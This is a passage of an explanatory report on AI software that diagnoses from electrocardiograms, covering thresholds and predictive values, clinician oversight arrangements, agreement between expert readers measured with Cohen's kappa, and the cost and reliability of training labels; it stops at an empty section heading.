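# Human oversight and evidence requirements for AI that diagnoses from heart signals

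## How machines read heart signals and how clinicians check them

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each normal heartbeat starts with an impulse in the sinoatrial node, a small patch of tissue in the right upper chamber. The impulse crosses the two upper chambers (the atria), slows at the atrioventricular node and runs down into the two lower chambers (the ventricles), which pump blood to the lungs and the body. Body tissue carries the resulting currents to the skin, and the ECG plots the voltage there against time. A normal beat produces a small P wave as the atria activate, a sharp QRS complex as the ventricles activate, and a rounded T wave as the ventricles recover. Clinicians look at the height, width, shape and spacing of these waves. They also check the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, because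 it shifts in many heart attacks.

Software has read these recordings for decades, usually with a clinician checking the result. The usefulness of that check depends on the recording, what the software is designed to detect, and which results the clinician sees.

### Recordings and conditions

The standard hospital ECG records 12 views of the heart, called leads, over about 10 seconds. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) describes the leads as projections of one electrical source onto different planes. The different planes let a reader locate damage. For example, a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart typically changes leads II, III and aVF.

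An ambulatory ECG records for days or weeks, usually with one to three leads. It lacks most of the spatial detail of a 12-lead ECG, but the longer recording suits rhythm faults that come and go. The 12-lead ECG can show a wider range of heart problems. *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) lists conduction faults, heart attacks, enlarged chambers and the effects of drugs among the things it can show.

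Handheld devices and watches record a single lead, often for 30 seconds. In *Screening for Atrial Fibrillation*, Pandiaraja, Brimicombe and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from SAFER, a British screening study in which 2,141 people aged 65 and over used such a device four times a day for one to four weeks. These traces tend to be lower in quality than hospital ones. *Telephone training to improve ECG quality in remote screening for atrial fibrillation* attributes this to dry electrodes, contact at the hands instead of the chest, incorrect grip and lack of supervision.

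Seven conditions come up repeatedly in research on ECG software:

- Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm in which the atria quiver, the P waves disappear and the risk of stroke rises about fivefold.
- Atrial flutter is a fast but organised rhythm of the atria, which often draws a sawtooth line.
- Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles and can kill within minutes.
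- Heart block is a delay or failure of the impulse on its way from the atria to the ventricles, and ranges from harmless to life-threatening.
- Asystole is the absence of electrical activity in the ventricles, close to a flat line on the ECG.
- Occlusion myocardial infarction is a heart attack in which a blocked coronary artery cuts off blood, sometimes without the raised ST segments that the usual criteria for an emergency (ST-elevation myocardial infarction, or STEMI) require.
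- Low ejection fraction is weak pumping by the left ventricle, which clinicians normally measure with ultrasound (an echocardiogram).

### Written rules and learned patterns

The first programs to read ECGs date from the 1960s and 1970s, and many machines in use still work the same way. A rule-based program finds each heartbeat, marks where every wave begins and ends, measures the durations and heights, and checks the measurements against written criteria. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* gives part of a typical rule: a QRS complex longer than 0.10 but shorter than 0.12 seconds, with no Q wave (an initial downward deflection) in certain leads. A clinician who doubts the result can measure the same wave and see whether the rule applied.

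Measurement is the weak point, because if the program marks the end of a wave in the wrong place, the error carries into every later step. The same review describes programs that misclassified an unusual right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the right ventricle, as a heart attack because they failed to locate where the QRS complex ended and the ST segment began. The American Heart Association also warned in its ECG standards that technical differences between makers' automated systems lead to significant differences in amplitudes, intervals and diagnostic statements.

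A neural network uses no written criteria. It takes in the raw voltages as a long series of numbers, passes them through many layers of simple calculations and produces a number for each diagnosis. During training, an algorithm compares that number with the label, the diagnosis somebody attached to the recording, and adjusts the calculations slightly to bring the two closer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a network to recognize six abnormalities of rhythm and conduction, using 2,322,513 recordings from 1,676,384 patients in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. Older methods often had to learn from small collections; one well-known database holds recordings from only 47 people.

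Most of the Brazilian network's mistakes were in borderline cases, where the textbook definition sets a sharp cut-off. For example, it would report an abnormally slow rhythm in a heart beating slightly faster than the limit of 50 beats a minute. The network had learned roughly where the limit lay, while a rule-based program that counted the beats correctly would have applied it exactly. A network also learns any errors in its labels, and experts often label the same recording differently. Researchers measure agreement between experts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

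### From a score to a diagnosis

The network outputs a score between 0 and 1. To turn the score into a diagnosis, developers choose a threshold, and the software reports the condition whenever the score is above it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and raising it does the reverse.

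*Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* shows how much accuracy a network can lose when its threshold is lowered to catch more abnormal recordings. At a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity, the network reached 79% and 84% respectively, and 83% of its answers were right. An older program caught 95% of the abnormal recordings in the same set. To match that, the researchers had to lower the network's threshold to 0.022, which reduced its share of right answers to 52%. This was no improvement on the older program, which was right 57% of the time.

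Software can also go to the other extreme. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a test on 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, in which a program raised no false alarms for STEMI but missed 42% of the true cases. Whether that is a good setting depends on how the harm of calling out a surgical team for nothing compares with that of delaying treatment while heart muscle dies.

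A network's score of 0.4 often does not mean a 40% chance of disease. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) ran a publicly released network on ECGs from 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. Its average score for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 0.40, but only 5.1% of the patients had the condition. The network still ranked a patient with the condition above one without it 78% of the time. Its scores for structural heart disease of any kind were much closer to the true rate. A clinician cannot tell from the score alone whether it matches the actual chance of disease.

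Sensitivity and specificity also leave out what a patient with a positive result most wants to know, namely whether the result is right. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right. Both depend on how common the condition is. Take a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and give it to 10,000 people:

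| | 100 people ill | 5,000 people ill |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 95 | 4,750 |
| False alarms | 495 | 250 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 250 |
| Rightly cleared | 9,405 | 4,750 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 95% |

Both columns describe the same test. When illness is rare, the 5% of healthy people it wrongly flags far outnumber the people who are ill. The negative predictive value in the first column is very high, but it would be 99% even if the software cleared everybody.

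Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested software for detecting low ejection fraction on 13,960 patients from four American institutions. Sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity 83.6%. In this group, 7.9% of patients had the condition, and 30.5% of positive results were correct. If only 2% had had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made fewer than one in ten positive results correct. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* concludes that a threshold acceptable among referred patients may overwhelm ultrasound departments when primary care adopts it.

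### What the trace can confirm

Kabra, Israni and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging role of artificial intelligence in cardiac electrophysiology*, distinguish between using AI to read an ECG as a trained reader would, such as by identifying the rhythm, and using it to detect things no reader can see, such as low ejection fraction.

A clinician can verify a software report of atrial fibrillation on the ECG itself by looking for P waves and checking the spacing of the beats. If the software reports low ejection fraction, however, the trace may show nothing that a cardiologist would recognise as a sign of it. The network has learned a statistical association between ECGs and ultrasound results, and only an ultrasound can confirm the diagnosis.

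A comparison from NewYork-Presbyterian, an American hospital system that helped develop the network EchoNext, suggests that the ECG trace is of little help to clinicians checking a network's answers. EchoNext looks for structural heart disease, such as faulty valves and weakened muscle. Thirteen cardiologists reviewed 3,200 ECGs, half of them with the network's help. They identified 64% of the structural problems alone and 69% with the network's help, while the network by itself identified 77%. The cardiologists must therefore have rejected some correct answers, which is unsurprising if they had no visible sign to judge them by. Medical Economics (2026) reported in June that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared EchoNext for six indications.

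An ultrasound after every alarm would reveal the false alarms but not the misses, because patients with a negative result have no particular reason to get one. Carter and colleagues could count the misses because all their patients had undergone ultrasound regardless of the result. About 170 of the 1,096 people with low ejection fraction were missed. Carter and colleagues suggest that a negative result could help doctors put off an ultrasound when nothing else points to disease. The same misses would occur in that use, and no one would know of them until symptoms or a later scan revealed them.

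Some conditions fall between the two uses. An experienced reader may recognise an occlusion myocardial infarction from subtle changes on the ECG, but angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries, determines whether the diagnosis is right. Atrial fibrillation is easy to see on an ECG while it lasts, but researchers have also trained networks to identify people who have it at other times from ECGs with a normal rhythm. A clinician can confirm that such an ECG looks normal but can't tell from it whether the prediction is right.

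### Three arrangements of oversight

In the oldest arrangement, known as over-reading, a clinician checks every automated report against the trace and accepts or corrects it. The clinician can catch both false alarms and missed diagnoses, provided the error is visible in the trace, and also has information that the software lacks. GE HealthCare (2022), which makes a widely used ECG program, tells users that a physician must always review the ECG. It cites a study of 391,208 heart attack patients, 30,759 of whom had a normal first ECG. For those patients, a correct reading of the trace would have been falsely reassuring, and only symptoms or other tests could have pointed to the heart attack.

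Physicians do not always correct a machine's errors, even when they have the chance. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* followed 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose automated reports gave one of those two diagnoses. The report was wrong for 89 of them. Physicians left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding, without good reason. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite conflicting evidence, may explain the uncorrected errors, but so could a lack of skill or time.

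Over-reading everything becomes impractical when recordings are long or numerous. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so a two-week recording holds well over a million beats. Under selective review, clinicians see only the cases that the software flags or classifies with low confidence. In SAFER, which used this approach, participants made 162,515 recordings. The software sent 12.4% of them to a nurse, who passed about a quarter of those on to two cardiologists. The cardiologists found 54 people with atrial fibrillation.

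The nurse and the cardiologists could catch false alarms, but not atrial fibrillation that the software missed in the roughly 142,000 recordings nobody opened. Pandiaraja and colleagues assumed that those recordings were free of atrial fibrillation because earlier work had found it in only about one in 11,600 such recordings. At that rate, roughly a dozen of the unopened recordings would have shown it. Few patients may have been missed as a result, since half the participants made 61 recordings or more and had many other chances to be flagged. But the total of 54 includes only people whom the software flagged at least once. Finding patients whom it cleared every time would require a clinician to review a sample of the cleared recordings.

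Pandiaraja and colleagues calculated that a narrower filter would have cut the number of reviews from 30,165 to 18,573 and still found all 54 people. Limiting it further to irregular rhythms would have removed another 429 reviews but missed one patient, whose atrial fibrillation the software had classed as fast and regular.

Leaving out unreadable traces can also lead to missed diagnoses. In SAFER, it would not have missed any, because people had so many other recordings. The risk is higher when people are screened in a single visit. In an Ethiopian study, *Performance of a Mobile Single-Lead Electrocardiogram Technology for Atrial Fibrillation Screening*, a handheld device classified the first trace for 78% of 1,500 participants, while cardiologists reading the same traces could classify 97%. Every trace that the device classified as normal was normal. Three that it could not classify showed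 atrial fibrillation, and a programme that sent only positive results for review would have missed them.

In autonomous use, the software's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case, so nobody can correct an error first. A public defibrillator, for example, determines whether a collapsed person needs a shock. Clinicians can review stored recordings afterwards to find recurring faults, which may protect later patients. A wrongful shock leaves an event to investigate, but if screening software wrongly clears someone, the error may never come to light.

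Products labeled "autonomous" can fall under different arrangements. The American Medical Association's coding system for medical services uses the word for three levels of software, which AMA's *CPT Appendix S* revised in May 2026. At Level I, a physician must still accept or reject each recommendation. At Level II, the physician has a chance to cancel the action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts treatment and continues unless a physician steps in. Selective review is also autonomous use for every recording that the software clears and nobody opens, although the name suggests supervision, and in SAFER this applied to seven in eight recordings.

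## Agreement studies of experts reading the same recording

An over-read can improve on an automated report only if the clinician's own reading is reliable. Tests of ECG software also often use expert readings as the reference standard. To assess how reliable these readings are, researchers have two or more experts read the same recordings independently and count how often their answers match. Such a study needs no outside evidence of what the patient had, so it can show that at least one reader was wrong but not which one, and it cannot detect a mistake that all the readers made.

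### Deriving Cohen's kappa

Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, compared the two cardiologists who read for the SAFER screening study. Both had long experience with handheld devices. Each independently sorted 1,843 single-lead ECGs into three categories:

| First cardiologist | Second: fibrillation | Second: not fibrillation | Second: cannot exclude it | Total |
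|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrillation | 144 | 84 | 7 | 235 |
| Not fibrillation | 28 | 1,424 | 37 | 1,489 |
| Cannot exclude it | 7 | 93 | 19 | 119 |
| Total | 179 | 1,601 | 63 | 1,843 |

They gave the same answer for 144 + 1,424 + 19 = 1,587 ECGs, or 86.1%. Much of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because both labeled most ECGs "not fibrillation". The first used that label for 80.8% of the ECGs and the second for 86.9%, so by chance they would both have chosen it 70.2% of the time (0.808 × 0.869). The same calculation gives 1.2% for fibrillation and 0.2% for "cannot exclude it", so total chance agreement is about 71.6%.

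Cohen's kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.861 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) = 0.51

The two cardiologists thus achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is moderate by a common convention. Hibbitt and colleagues also calculated a weighted kappa, counting a disagreement involving "cannot exclude it" as half a disagreement, and got 0.58.

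Most of the 86.1% agreement comes from ECGs that neither cardiologist found suspicious. At least one cardiologist diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 270 ECGs, and both diagnosed it in 144 of those (53%). In another 112, one diagnosed it and the other ruled it out.

The cardiologists also gave an overall diagnosis to each of the 190 people whose recordings they received, with a kappa of 0.42. Both diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 44 people, and they gave contradictory diagnoses for 31. SAFER eventually reported 54 people with the condition, so at least ten of those diagnoses depended on how the cardiologists resolved a disagreement.

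Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the mix of recordings. Among the SAFER ECGs that the software had not marked as possible fibrillation, the cardiologists agreed 92.5% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.23. Among the marked ones, they agreed 82.8% of the time and kappa was 0.53. Nearly all the unmarked ECGs were free of fibrillation, so chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, leaving little room for agreement beyond chance.

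Raw agreement percentages are also hard to compare between studies, because some studies include many more easy recordings than others. In SAFE, an earlier British trial, cardiologists agreed on 99.7% of 2,592 12-lead ECGs, but 93% of those ECGs were normal. In SAFER, the software and a nurse had already removed most of the easy recordings, and fewer than 1% of those left were normal.

### Agreement by diagnosis and setting

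Some diagnoses are much easier to agree on than others. Two cardiologists read 827 twelve-lead ECGs for the test set of the Brazilian network. Ribeiro and colleagues report a kappa of 0.964 for left bundle branch block (a delay in the signal to the left ventricle), 0.831 for atrial fibrillation, and 0.741 for first-degree heart block, the mildest form of heart block. Left bundle branch block changes the shape of the QRS complex in many leads, while first-degree block depends on whether a single interval exceeds a limit.

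Both Brazilian readers saw the same automatic measurements and chose from a fixed list of diagnoses, which probably made them agree more often. The test set contained only 28 cases of first-degree block, 30 of left bundle branch block and 13 of atrial fibrillation, so one or two different answers would have shifted these kappas noticeably.

Agreement was lower in intensive care. In *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care*, Galanty, Hulleman and colleagues (2026) had six physicians read 600 ten-second segments from bedside monitors in Amsterdam, with two physicians reading each segment. The median kappa between pairs was 0.49 for atrial fibrillation and 0.60 for sinus rhythm. Patients in intensive care move, staff handle them during monitoring, and many have several heart problems at once. The stored recordings also lacked some leads, and most had either two or eight.

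Fewer leads make a recording harder to read, even when the patients are the same. Hibbitt and colleagues cite a hospital study of abnormally fast rhythms in which agreement between readers (kappa) was 0.97 with 12 leads and 0.76 with one. For atrial fibrillation on single-lead ECGs, they found kappas from 0.28 to 0.94 in earlier studies, with the lowest in studies outside hospital.

Fernstad, Svennberg and colleagues (2024) collected 18,005 one-minute single-lead ECGs in Stockholm for the SMARTBEATS study, reported in *Validation of a novel smartphone-based photoplethysmographic method for ambulatory heart rhythm diagnostics*. The 280 participants recorded themselves at home for a month, starting just after they received an electric shock to restore a normal rhythm. Two cardiologists disagreed on whether the rhythm was sinus or abnormal in only 223 recordings (1.2%).

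The splits were far more common for atrial flutter than for fibrillation. One reader chose flutter and the other sinus rhythm on 107 recordings, equal to 29.6% of the 362 finally read as flutter. For fibrillation, the figure was 116 out of 4,911, or 2.4%. Flutter can make the ventricles beat at regular intervals, so the irregular spacing that helps readers recognize fibrillation may be missing, and a single lead may show the sawtooth line poorly. These percentages are approximate because some of the disputed recordings may have ended up in the sinus rhythm group. They also exclude other disagreements, such as whether a trace was readable, on which the two readers differed in 3.7% of recordings.

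### High figures that measure something else

*VitalDB Arrhythmia Database* (Eun, Shim and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.930, higher than most of these. Five anaesthesiologists labelled heartbeats and rhythms in operating-theatre recordings from 482 patients. At least two of them labelled each segment independently, and the group met to resolve disagreements. The kappa compares the first labels with the final consensus, so it does not measure agreement between independent readers.

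The first labels helped to determine that consensus. When two readers agreed at the start, the final label would normally match both, and when they disagreed it would often match one. The SAFER table shows how much difference this makes. If the final label had always followed one of the two cardiologists, each half the time, each would have matched the final labels on 1,715 ECGs, or 93%, and kappa would have been about 0.75 instead of 0.51, although neither had changed a reading. In VitalDB, 45 of the 482 cases, or 9.3%, needed a decision by the full committee, which is a better sign of how difficult the readings were.

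A Norwegian screening trial found even higher agreement, but its second readers checked only recordings that a first cardiologist had read as atrial fibrillation. Haraldsen and Berge (2025), in *Reliability of continuous single-lead patch ECG interpretation for atrial fibrillation detection*, found that the second reading confirmed fibrillation in 120 of 121 people (99.2%) who had worn a patch for about a week. A week of continuous recording gives readers much more to go on than 30 seconds, which may explain much of the result. The 99.2% doesn't account for fibrillation that the first cardiologist missed, and the second readers could infer the first cardiologist's conclusion.

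### Why experts disagree

Poor signal is the most obvious cause of disagreement. In SAFER, the cardiologists agreed on 88.0% of the ECGs of adequate quality and 63.3% of the poor ones, where kappa fell to 0.13. Extra readers can only guess at a P wave hidden by noise, but another recording can help. The cardiologists agreed on the diagnosis for 80.0% of participants with at least 67 adequate ECGs, compared with 52.6% of those with fewer.

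Still, poor signal explains only part of the disagreement in SAFER. The low-quality group contained just 139 ECGs, so about four-fifths of the 256 disagreements were over ECGs of adequate quality. The true share may be somewhat smaller, because the cardiologists did not label poor quality systematically.

Many of the remaining disagreements probably arise because experts set different thresholds for a diagnosis. SAFER required fibrillation to last for the whole readable trace but gave the cardiologists no other definition. When the two cardiologists contradicted each other, only the first diagnosed fibrillation in 84 cases and only the second in 28. Occasional slips would probably have been split more evenly, so the imbalance suggests that the first cardiologist needed less evidence to diagnose fibrillation.

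In *Accuracy and variability of cardiologist interpretation of single lead electrocardiograms* (2023), Pipilas, Khurshid and colleagues found much larger differences between individuals. They had 15 cardiologists read the same 200 handheld ECGs and compared the answers with 12-lead ECGs from the same day. Sensitivity for atrial fibrillation ranged from 50% to 90.6% and specificity from 41.3% to 94.6%. Some apparent errors may have been correct readings, since fibrillation can start or stop within a day, but that cannot explain why cardiologists reading identical traces differed so widely. Adding readers would show where most cardiologists set the threshold for diagnosing atrial fibrillation, but deciding where it should be requires a clearer definition or evidence about which patients benefit from treatment.

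Missing clinical context also matters, especially for heart attacks. Shvilkin, Zdolšek and colleagues (2026), in *Acute Coronary Syndrome Risk Prediction Using Portable Cable-Free ECG Device*, asked doctors to judge whether patients with chest pain at a Belgrade hospital had a heart attack or a related emergency. Five cardiologists who saw only the ECG had an alpha of 0.380, where, as with kappa, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three chest pain physicians who also knew the symptoms and risk factors reached 0.511. The panels had different members, so the extra information may not account for the whole gap. If it does, the remedy is to give readers that information rather than add more readers who would also lack it.

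Extra readers help most with plain reading errors. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians gave the same first reading for 71% of the ECGs. Most disagreements involved debatable findings such as ST-segment or T-wave changes, but in three ECGs at least one physician missed third-degree heart block, the most severe form. For the Brazilian test set, a cardiologist reviewed residents' and medical students' mistakes with them. Emergency residents and medical students misunderstood definitions more often than cardiology residents did. All three groups had lapses of attention at a similar rate, so more training in cardiology had not removed them.

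If each reader overlooks a visible finding 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three readers will overlook it only 2.8% of the time. The benefit disappears when readers make the same mistake for the same reason.

In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026), five emergency specialists read 36 ECGs from patients who had gone for emergency angiography, which had found a blocked artery in 24. Agreement on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers, was 0.399 among the specialists and 0.086 among five residents. The specialists' majority vote missed eight of the 24 blockages. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it referred to a blockage causing a STEMI, while the reference standard also included blockages without raised ST segments. Specialists who applied the STEMI criteria correctly could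 therefore all give the same wrong answer.

### Ways of settling disputes

A test usually needs one right answer per recording, so researchers turn conflicting readings into a single label. The simplest method is a majority vote among an odd number of readers. It keeps their judgements independent, but the label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared majority voting with discussion, using photographs of the retina instead of ECGs. Three retinal specialists graded 1,958 photographs for damage caused by diabetes, then discussed every disagreement until all three agreed. The majority vote of their first grades missed 11.9% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse disease, and individual specialists missed between 18% and 26%. Because the same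 three people produced both sets of grades, the comparison shows that discussion changed their answers, and their reasons suggest that it often improved them. Marks left by dust on the lens had repeatedly looked like disease, and the specialists recognised them once they looked together. They also agreed on more exact boundaries between grades, which resolved many of their early disputes.

Discussion also has drawbacks. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, note that panel members influence each other, for better or worse. The final label does not show whether evidence persuaded a member or the member gave way to a senior colleague. For this reason, researchers in *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* kept three panel members unaware of each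 other's diagnoses and took the majority view. A panel may also become stricter than ordinary practice. The retinal specialists said that they had worked more precisely than clinicians usually do, so a score against their consensus does not show how well software would agree with clinicians in an ordinary clinic.

A senior arbiter takes less expert time, because the arbiter reads only the disputed cases. But the arbiter's personal threshold determines the answer for all the hardest recordings, and no one checks the cases where the first two readers agreed on a wrong answer. The Amsterdam researchers reduced this second risk by also sending the arbiter cases in which both readers felt unsure, but two confident readers could still make the same mistake. Kappa between the first readers and the arbiter was only 0.35. This is not evidence that the arbiter was unreliable, because an arbiter can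 agree with only one of two readers who give opposite answers.

It also matters whether the arbiter sees the earlier readings. In the Brazilian study the senior specialist saw both, which could help them notice an overlooked detail but could also sway their decision. In SMARTBEATS the third cardiologist read the recording without seeing them, and a meeting settled the cases in which all three differed.

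Researchers can also record the disagreement, either by storing every reader's answer or by adding a category for uncertainty. *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* labelled patients "indeterminate" when their experts reached no majority. Bertens and colleagues point out that recording how certain a diagnosis is lets researchers give doubtful cases less weight in the analysis, and developers can use the same information in training. But readers may disagree about which cases are uncertain. In SAFER, one cardiologist chose "cannot exclude it" 119 times and the other 63 times, but both chose it for only 19 ECGs. Storing every answer can also make a simple mistake look like a reasonable difference of opinion.

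Readers of published studies often cannot tell which method produced the labels. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that used expert panels as the reference standard, and only 29 reported how the panel handled disagreements. *The LEADING guideline* has since proposed reporting standards for such panels. Bertens and colleagues recommend having the same members assess every patient, but this becomes difficult in large studies. One test on 14,606 ambulatory ECGs needed 17 panels of cardiologists.

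### Effects on measured accuracy

If a program reproduced the second SAFER cardiologist's readings exactly and the first cardiologist's readings were the reference standard, its sensitivity for atrial fibrillation would be 61% (144 of 235) and its positive predictive value 80% (144 of 179). If it instead reproduced the first cardiologist's readings and the second's were the reference standard, its sensitivity would be 80% and its positive predictive value 61%. A developer could therefore report either result for a program that read as well as a highly experienced cardiologist.

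Even rare errors in the reference standard can greatly distort measured sensitivity when the condition is rare. If 200 of 10,000 people are ill, and a panel recognises all 200 but wrongly labels 1% of the healthy people as ill, the panel will label 298 people as ill. A perfect program would flag only the 200 who are ill and have a measured sensitivity of 67%, while a program that had learned to repeat the panel's mistakes would score 100%. Leaving disputed recordings out of the test set raises the scores but removes the cases in which a clinician would most want help.

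An unreliable reference standard can also hide progress. Krause and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs of increasing resolution and tested how well they detected mild or worse disease. The sharper images improved the results by only about 1% when measured against the majority vote, but when measured against the consensus, they raised the chance that the network would rank a diseased eye above a healthy one from 95.2% to 98.4%.

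Panel members who see the output of the software under test may lean towards its answer, which raises its measured accuracy without any improvement in the software. Bertens and colleagues suggest asking the panel for a diagnosis before and after revealing the output, so that researchers can measure the effect.

Where an independent test exists, such as angiography for a blocked artery, it avoids many of these problems. Atrial fibrillation is diagnosed from the ECG itself, so the best available check is usually a better ECG recorded at the same time. Hibbitt and colleagues cite a hospital study that recorded handheld and 12-lead ECGs together. Two senior cardiologists read the handheld traces, with a third reviewing any disagreement, and they reached 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity against the 12-lead ECGs. People who record themselves at home seldom have a simultaneous 12-lead ECG, and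 none was available for the disputed SAFER recordings.

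## Labelling costs and experiments in training on imperfect labels

Panels and arbiters make labels more reliable, but every extra reading takes expert time, and networks train on far more ECGs than a panel could read. Developers therefore rely mostly on labels produced for other purposes. Random errors in these labels tend to cancel out over many recordings, because most similar traces still have the right label. But if the same kind of trace gets the same wrong label every time, the network learns the mistake.

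### The price of 100,000 labels

In 2026, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays a physician $8.35 to interpret a 12-lead ECG and write the report, according to D3rx's *CPT Code 93010*. This fee can serve as a rough price for one label. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, health professionals took an average of 22 to 25 seconds to read an ECG that was normal or showed one of two kinds of STEMI.

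The cost of using a third reader only for disputes depends on how often the first two disagree. For *Atrial fibrillation detection in outpatient electrocardiogram monitoring*, two cardiologists labelled 2,589 recordings from handheld devices, and a third settled the 124 on which they differed (4.8%). The rate is higher when readers choose among more diagnoses. Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2025), in *CODE-II*, had several cardiologists label 8,475 twelve-lead ECGs with 66 possible diagnoses, and the reviewers did not all agree on 25.6% of them. For 100,000 ECGs, these figures give:

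| Arrangement | Readings | Cost at $8.35 each | Hours at 25 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 100,000 | $835,000 | 694 |
| Two readers, a third for 4.8% | 204,800 | $1.71 million | 1,422 |
| Two readers, a third for 25.6% | 225,600 | $1.88 million | 1,567 |
| Three readers | 300,000 | $2.51 million | 2,083 |

Using the third reader only when the first two disagree saves between a quarter and a third of the cost of three full readings. Actual costs could differ a good deal from these estimates. They could be lower because the Medicare fee also covers office costs and malpractice insurance, which a research team may not have to pay. But 25 seconds is probably too short for a careful label, since only 60.5% of the British professionals recognised the posterior STEMI, and longer readings would raise the cost.

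Much of the money would also go on labelling ECGs that add little to a network's training. Abreu and colleagues assembled 2,735,269 ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth service, not counting their test set. Half were normal, and 1.9% showed atrial fibrillation. At that rate, $835,000 of labelling would yield about 1,900 examples of atrial fibrillation, at roughly $440 each. Paying for one reading of every ECG in the collection would cost $22.8 million.

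Ambulatory recordings take more work to label, because some classifiers need a label for every heartbeat. In *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis*, Kontou, Miroshnikova and colleagues (2026) trained their classifier mainly on more than 1.5 million beats that clinicians had annotated by hand, about as many as one heart produces in 15 days.

Some teams save specialists' time by having other staff read the ECGs first. In *A community effort to assess and improve computerized interpretation*, two technicians and two doctors labelled 15,357 ECGs from four Chinese hospitals. A technician labelled each ECG, then a doctor reviewed it. The doctor saw the technician's answer, so the second reading was not independent.

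### Routine reports, nurses' notes and other tests

Hospitals already hold millions of ECGs with physician-signed diagnoses. J. Weston Hughes and colleagues used 992,748 of them to develop and test a network for 38 diagnoses. In Cardiovascular Business' *AI model evaluates ECG data as well as cardiologists*, Hughes describes the labels as cardiologist-confirmed text diagnoses, which most institutions have readily available.

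Oikonomou, Aminorroaya and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms*, described ECG-GPT, a network that writes a diagnosis statement from an image of an ECG. They trained it on 2.9 million ECGs and their accompanying diagnosis statements, recorded at an American health system between 2000 and 2022, then validated it on 4.1 million ECGs from seven settings. Its accuracy across 26 diagnoses ranged from 93% to 99%. However, accuracy, like negative predictive value, can be high for a rare condition even if a program never reports it. A more informative measure is the chance that the program ranks an ECG with the condition above one without it, which ranged from 80% to 95% for rhythm disorders.

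Physicians write reports in free text, which developers must turn into fixed categories. In *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues, 2026), two cardiologists sorted 10,075 distinct diagnostic phrases into 77 categories, and a third settled disagreements. Software then applied these categories to more than a million reports, so the cardiologists did not have to label each one by hand. They judged only what the phrases meant, so any misreading of the ECG stayed in the label. A report may also leave out a harmless finding, and training then treats the finding as absent.

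The Brazilian telehealth service's earlier text reports needed so much revision that researchers could prepare only six diagnoses for training. Its more than 40 cardiologists now choose from the 66 standard categories as they report, so their routine work produces usable labels.

Nurses' entries are another cheap source of labels. Intensive care nurses in Amsterdam record each patient's heart rhythm about once an hour. Galanty and colleagues matched these entries to ten-second ECG segments recorded within a minute of the stated time. Physicians who checked a sample confirmed 91% of the atrial fibrillation labels and 77% of the sinus rhythm labels. Some of the errors may come from inexact timing, because nurses often round the time to the full hour and the rhythm can change between the observation and the stated time.

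Using results from other tests as labels avoids disagreement between ECG readers. To label ECGs for weak pumping, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues paired each one with the nearest ultrasound, taken up to 90 days before or seven days after it. A patient's heart can change within three months, so some ultrasounds will not match the heart's condition at the time of the ECG. Ultrasound results also exist only for patients whom a doctor referred for the test, usually because something suggested heart disease. The training data therefore include few healthy people like those the network would be used to screen.

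More invasive tests produce fewer labels. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence* used catheter studies inside the heart to label the common form of atrial flutter and the fast atrial rhythms that resemble it. Its network was right 86% of the time, about as often as expert electrophysiologists, but was trained on few patients. Labels based on tests can also depend on human judgement. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues used genetic tests to label long QT syndrome, an inherited fault that can cause dangerous rhythms, and specialists had to decide how to count gene variants of uncertain significance.

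### Labels that began as automated reports

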